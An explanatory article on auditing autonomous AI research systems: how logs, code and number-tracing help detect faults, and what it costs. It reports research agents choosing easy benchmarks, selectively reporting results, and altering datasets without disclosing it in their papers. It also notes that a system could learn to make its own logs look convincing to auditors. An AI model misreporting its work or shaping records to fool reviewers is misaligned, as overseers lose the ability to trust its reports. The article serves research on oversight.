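Some AI systems now carry out whole research projects, from choosing a question to writing and running the experiments and writing a paper about the results. The paper is the rendered output, and the code and configuration files behind it are the nearest thing to a specification. A renderer produces a chart mechanically from its specification and data, but a language model writes the paper, often after running many versions of the code and picking which results to present. To learn how the system got from the code to the paper, an auditor needs the *logs*, which record the system's plans, the programs it ran and what each run returned.

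Developers often release the code without the logs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 research systems and found that 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. The survey did not test whether any of the code still runs.

### What the paper shows on its own

Some systems check their own figures before finishing a paper. According to Ding and colleagues, these checks assess whether a figure is readable and plausible, but don't recompute the plotted values from the data. If South's average satisfaction score is 54 and the system draws a readable bar at 57, the figure passes.

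Reviewers of finished papers also miss contradictions within the paper itself. In *When Figures Disagree with Text* (2026), six models reviewed 31 complete manuscripts, each with a figure that human reviewers had found to conflict with the text. The models mentioned the flawed figure in 60.6% of 1,445 reviews but diagnosed the contradiction in only 3.3%. In a separate run, naming the figure raised the diagnosis rate from 4.3% to 20.4%, while a general instruction to check for consistency didn't help. These contradictions could be found without logs, so a reviewer who has only the paper will probably miss much of what can be found in it.

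### Four faults in automated research

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for faults that can be completely invisible in a paper. They tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task they had invented so that the models couldn't rely on memory. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The research system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples. It should train the program on one part of the data, use a second part, the validation set, to choose between designs, and measure the final design once on a third part, the test set.

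The first possible fault was choosing easy benchmarks. The researchers made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and asked each system to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices fairly evenly over five levels of difficulty. When the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest level rose from 18% to 47%.

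The second was *data leakage*, in which information from the test set reaches the program during training. To detect it, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would be suspicious. Neither system trained on the test set. But The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs, after it replaced the supplied dataset with its own or used only part of it. Its papers sometimes didn't mention these changes to the data.

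To test for misuse of metrics, the researchers supplied two equally reasonable accuracy metrics, one giving extra weight to sequences with many different shapes and the other to sequences with many colours. They corrupted the test labels so that one metric would give worse results. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whether or not it gave the better result. The researchers found arbitrary choices but no sign that either system chose metrics to make its results look good.

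The most serious problem was selective reporting. Both systems run several candidate experiments and score them internally to decide which to develop or report. The researchers ranked sets of five candidates by their training and validation results, then reversed the test scores so that the candidate ranked last had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, up from none before the change. Agent Laboratory chose it in 10%, up from 1%.

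Picking the program with the best test score inflates the reported result, even if every run is done properly. Suppose a system tests ten programs on 1,000 examples each and reports the best score. If each program would get 70% of examples right in the long run and their errors are independent, luck alone would raise the reported score to about 72%, with nothing wrong in the winning program.

### The same auditor with logs and code

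Luo and colleagues then tested whether a model auditor could find these faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. Gemini 2.5 Flash received the task description, rules for recognizing that one fault, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. The table shows the percentage of projects it flagged.

| Fault | Paper alone: faulty projects | Paper alone: sound projects | With logs and code: faulty projects | With logs and code: sound projects |
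|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | 67 | 52 | 87 | 42 |
| Data leakage | 47 | 56 | 83 | 22 |
| Metric misuse | 42 | 44 | 76 | 29 |
| Selective reporting | 32 | 25 | 67 | 27 |

The auditor's overall accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone, compared with 50% for guessing, and 74.0% with the logs and code. For data leakage and metric misuse, the auditor with only the paper flagged sound projects slightly more often than faulty ones.

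Auditors most clearly need the logs to detect selective reporting. The winning program's code doesn't show that nine others ran and lost, so an auditor has to compare the paper with a record of every attempt. Data leakage can be visible in the code alone, for example as a line that adds the test set to the training data. For benchmarks and metrics, the code shows what the system used, while the logs can also show which alternatives it considered and when it dropped them. Luo and colleagues describe the roles of logs and code in much the same way, but their published comparison gave the auditor both or neither, so it doesn't measure how much each contributed.

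The experiment may also make logs look more reliable than they are. Leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers added them to existing projects by hand. For leakage, they edited the logs to match, whereas a real system might leak data without recording it. The published prompt for selective reporting also oddly ends by asking whether the paper involves data leakage. If the researchers used that wording, it may have lowered the score for selective reporting.

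False alarms remained common even with all the evidence. The auditor flagged 30% of sound projects on average, so if one project in five had a given fault, only about 39% of the flags for that fault would be right. If the auditor checked for all four faults, about 77% of entirely sound projects would get at least one flag, given the rates in the table and assuming independent mistakes.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Beyond the Text* when they adapted this auditor and ran it on 96 AI-written research projects, 28 of which had code that didn't match the paper. It flagged all 28, but the published percentages imply that it also flagged 66 of the other 68. Their own system, ReAgent, lists the claims in the paper and then looks for the code behind each one. It flagged 23 of the 28 faulty projects and 16 of the 68 sound ones. The comparison puts the older auditor at a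 disadvantage because it wasn't designed to match claims with code.

### Tracing each number to its source

A program can check some claims without relying on a model's judgment. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, studied CrossAudit, which can require every number in a report to have a note naming the file and the exact text it came from. A program then opens the file and checks that the number is there.

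Suppose a research agent averages three satisfaction scores from South: 50, 54 and 58. The log contains the line `mean_south = 54.0`, the results file copies that value and cites the line, and the report gives the average as 54 and cites the results file. If the agent types 45 in the report, the program finds the mismatch. But if the log, the results file and the report all contain 57, the program finds no mismatch. This is a *consistent error*, a wrong value that appears identically in every file the auditor compares.

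Dong tested this with 74 short scientific programs that had passed tests written by scientists. Dong packaged each one with its inputs, a log, a results file and a one-paragraph report. A second copy of each package contained a fault. In 49 of these copies, the files disagreed, for example because a sign had flipped in one of them. In the other 25, the log, results file and report all had the same wrong value, which was either 1,000 times too large or 5% off.

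Tracing the numbers flagged all 49 inconsistent packages and none of the 25 with a consistent error. It also flagged none of the 74 sound packages. A model auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, read each package four times and flagged 23 of the 25 consistent errors, usually by working out the answer from the code and inputs. In one case it calculated that a measure of the difference between two probability distributions should be 1, where the report gave 1,000. Two of the 23 flags rested on calculations that were themselves wrong, which leaves 21 sound findings. (The model's results on the 49 inconsistent packages aren't independent evidence, because its prompt included the output of the tracing program.)

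The two methods fail differently because tracing compares copies of a number, while the model calculates the number again. Tracing shows exactly whether the copies agree, but it can't check them against anything outside the files. The model can miscalculate, and it can only handle calculations small enough to work through in text.

Rerunning the program also produces a new number, and more reliably. It caught 70 of the 74 faulty packages. The four misses came from the comparison, which ignored differences below a tiny fixed amount, so a true result of 0.000000000001 could grow a thousandfold and still count as unchanged. An auditor can avoid most such misses by also comparing the relative size of the two values. More importantly, rerunning a program with a wrong formula reproduces the wrong answer.

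The model also flagged 12 of the 74 sound packages. Dong read each flag and judged eight to be correct, because the packages contained unintended mistakes. In several, the report said the inputs came from a particular file when they were written into the program itself. A false-alarm rate can therefore partly measure errors in the test. But the findings in this study were rated only by models, including the AI agent that ran it, so a human needs to check the split between eight and four.

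### Faulty data and faulty code

In a second study, Dong gave the same model auditor 280 samples of scientific data, such as measurements of concrete strength and power-plant output. Each sample had 120 rows and came with a card describing the columns and their units, and half the samples had a planted fault. For comparison, a *validator* applied fixed rules written from the cards, such as a ban on negative values in a column that can't be negative.

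The validator flagged 92 of the 140 faulty samples and the model flagged 65. They had only 45 of these in common, so together they flagged 112. The validator flagged none of the sound samples, while the model flagged four, each with a request for fuller column descriptions.

The rules covered negative values, duplicated rows, rounded numbers and the placeholder −999, which some systems use for missing data. They often missed swapped columns and mixed units, where each value could still be within its allowed range. The model identified the fault in 18 of the 28 cases of this kind that the validator missed. For example, it flagged an average radius of 1.6 picometres as impossible for three atoms whose radii differ by up to 135 picometres. Someone had converted that one value to a unit 100 times larger.

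The model found none of the 20 samples with duplicated rows, which a program can find immediately. Neither method found any of the 20 samples in which the outcome column had been partly shuffled. Every value in that column is plausible, and only its relation to the rest of the row is wrong. An auditor would need to test that relation statistically or compare the rows with the original data.

Results depended heavily on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 67 of the 140 sound samples, and in at least 48 of them it made a claim the file contradicted, such as a wrong number of rows.

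In a third study, the model reviewed scientific code without seeing any tests. Each program carried out one step of a larger problem. Dong described the task in two ways. The table shows the percentage of programs that the model flagged in at least one of eight readings.

| Task description | Faulty code (81 programs) | Correct code (150 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 87.7 | 68.7 |
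| The step under review, with the rest as background | 72.8 | 36.0 |

With the first description, which didn't name the step, the model sometimes objected that correct code didn't solve the whole problem. Naming the step removed nearly half of the flags on correct code and raised precision on this set from about 41% to 52%. Recall fell by 14.8 percentage points, although one of the study's significance tests left some doubt about that drop. Part of the lost recall probably came from faulty programs that the model had flagged only as incomplete, without finding the actual fault. Some labels may also be wrong, because experts have found contradictory instructions and overly strict tests in SciCode, the collection that supplied the problems.

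A vague task description limits what any reviewer can find. Dong also tested auditors on short everyday Python functions, and 57 of the 110 faulty ones went undetected in all 20 readings by three families of models. Two model raters judged that for 44 of these 57, the description did not make clear what the function should do in the case that failed.

### When the numbers reproduce but the method differs

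A paper can describe its code incorrectly even when rerunning that code reproduces the reported numbers. Of the 96 projects that Shen and colleagues audited, 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but the code in 8 of those didn't match the paper. ReAgent caught seven of the eight by reading the code. In one project from the collection, the paper credited a lower error to one technique, but the program used another.

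This kind of check needs a threshold for what counts as a mismatch, because every paper leaves out details. *ScientistOne* (2026) has a model compare the method section with the code and counts only a fundamentally different algorithm as misaligned. That should prevent many false alarms, but the check could miss a smaller undisclosed change that affects the result.

An auditor can't tell from reading the code whether it produced the published numbers, so there is still reason to run it. But a different result doesn't prove that a claim is false. In one project, the reported image-quality score was 32.24 and the rerun gave 30.66, but the rerun had skipped a stage because the file that should have held the trained model contained a web page. Shen and colleagues recorded this project as blocked rather than mismatched. They had started with 188 projects and set aside 92 that they couldn't audit,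 79 of them because data or trained models were unavailable.

Missing records were also more common than mismatches in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper audited claims by four research systems, checking whether the cited sources supported the idea, the code matched the idea and the experiments supported the conclusion. Its counts for the three systems built by others add up to 344 checks, of which 14 found a mismatch and 172 couldn't be settled from the records. Wang, Li and colleagues built the fourth system, Xcientist, which keeps links between sources, designs, code and results. Its claims had 3 mismatches and 26 unsettled cases in 362 checks.

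Wang and colleagues combine the two kinds of case in a single "claim drift rate", which makes the other systems look less accurate than the evidence warrants, because most of the gap is in record-keeping. But the 172 unsettled cases may include more mismatches, since a claim can't be checked against a missing record. The researchers were also auditing their own system against its rivals.

### Reproducibility audits at a conference

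Conferences have begun to use AI agents to check whether a paper's results can be reproduced. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes an audit of 36 accepted papers at STAI-X 2026. (This is Yukun Dong, not Zhaohe Dong, who carried out the CrossAudit study.) The organizers wouldn't publish a paper in the proceedings until its authors had resolved any problems.

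For each figure or table, the authors filled in a checklist with the command to run, the expected output and anything that outsiders couldn't reproduce. An AI agent then had up to 30 minutes to check that figure or table, and a second agent reviewed its findings. People compared the redrawn figures with the published ones and approved every request before the authors saw it.

Of the 133 figures and tables, 48 produced fresh output and 85 didn't. The agents concluded that authors needed to act on 17 of the 85 failures and on 3 of the 48 successes, where the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper. Most failures had an acceptable explanation, such as private data or an experiment too long for the time limit. After review, the organizers sent authors 20 requests about ten papers. Fourteen were about missing code, and nine of those were for the same paper.

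The authors resolved all 20 requests to the reviewers' satisfaction, but this doesn't mean that the agents reproduced all 20 results. In six cases, the agent couldn't run all the code but recommended closing the request because the missing code had been supplied.

The checklists also influenced what the agents looked for. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of those ten papers with complete and blank checklists, three times each. The agents asked for action in 58% of assessments with the complete checklists and 72% with the blank ones. Some of the requests that the complete checklists prevented were probably unnecessary, but the checklists could also steer an agent away from a fault. In one complete checklist, the instruction was to build a table from saved results, and the agents did only that in all three runs. The numbers in the table reproduced correctly, but an agent with a blank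 checklist traced them back further and found that the code used a different threshold from the one in the paper.

Repeated audits didn't fully agree with each other either. Given the same papers and complete checklists, the agents flagged 22, 25 and 21 of 39 items for action. Reviewers also had to correct some mistakes, including a report that code was missing when it was in another file. The same paper describes a separate effort at ICML, a larger conference, where organizers withdrew a claim that a result was wrong after learning that the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

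### What the extra evidence costs

Rerunning experiments often takes the most resources. At STAI-X, the agents couldn't fully check 68 of the 133 items within the available time and resources. The models also use a lot of computing. Each repeat audit, with or without a checklist, processed an average of 25 million *tokens* (the word fragments that language models read and write) per paper, and each reassessment of revised material processed 13 million.

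Some of the most useful checks are much faster than a rerun. *From Output Quality to Auditability* (Qian and Ge, 2026) gives an invented example in which an AI agent reports that its method scored 58.1 and an older one scored 52.3. Rerunning the new method takes about 40 minutes on a graphics processor and confirms the 58.1, but it doesn't reveal that the two methods were tested on different data. Comparing two lines in the configuration files reveals this in about three seconds and shows that the scores don't support the claimed improvement of 5.8 points. The times are illustrative, but the fault is realistic.

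The volume of the logs is also a problem. A system that tries ten experiments produces roughly ten times as much material as one that tries a single experiment, and an auditor looking for selective reporting needs all of it. A model reviewer may miss problems in that much material, since the one in the CrossAudit study overlooked duplicated rows in tables of only 120 rows. Asking the research system to summarize its own logs would reduce the reading, but it would also let the system leave out failed runs. A simple program can list every run with its settings and scores, which is enough for an auditor to see that the paper reports the best of ten.

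Logs can also contain information that outsiders shouldn't see. A log of the satisfaction study might include customers' names and comments, and Shen and colleagues found exposed login credentials among the problems in their collection. The STAI-X organizers gave each paper a private repository so that its authors and reviewers could discuss the evidence without publishing it. A company can remove names and passwords before sharing its logs, but it should keep an entry for every run. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the company removed personal data or an inconvenient result.

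Finally, someone has to establish that the logs are genuine. Qian and Ge point out that the system under review usually produces the records that auditors use to judge it, and could learn to make them look convincing. As with charts, the remedy is a record that the system can't edit, in this case a log kept by the computer that runs the experiments. Such a log wouldn't show that an accurately recorded measurement was flawed. Ding and colleagues give the example of studies that replace human participants with language models, which can find effects that are in the right direction but too large. Detecting that error requires data from real people.
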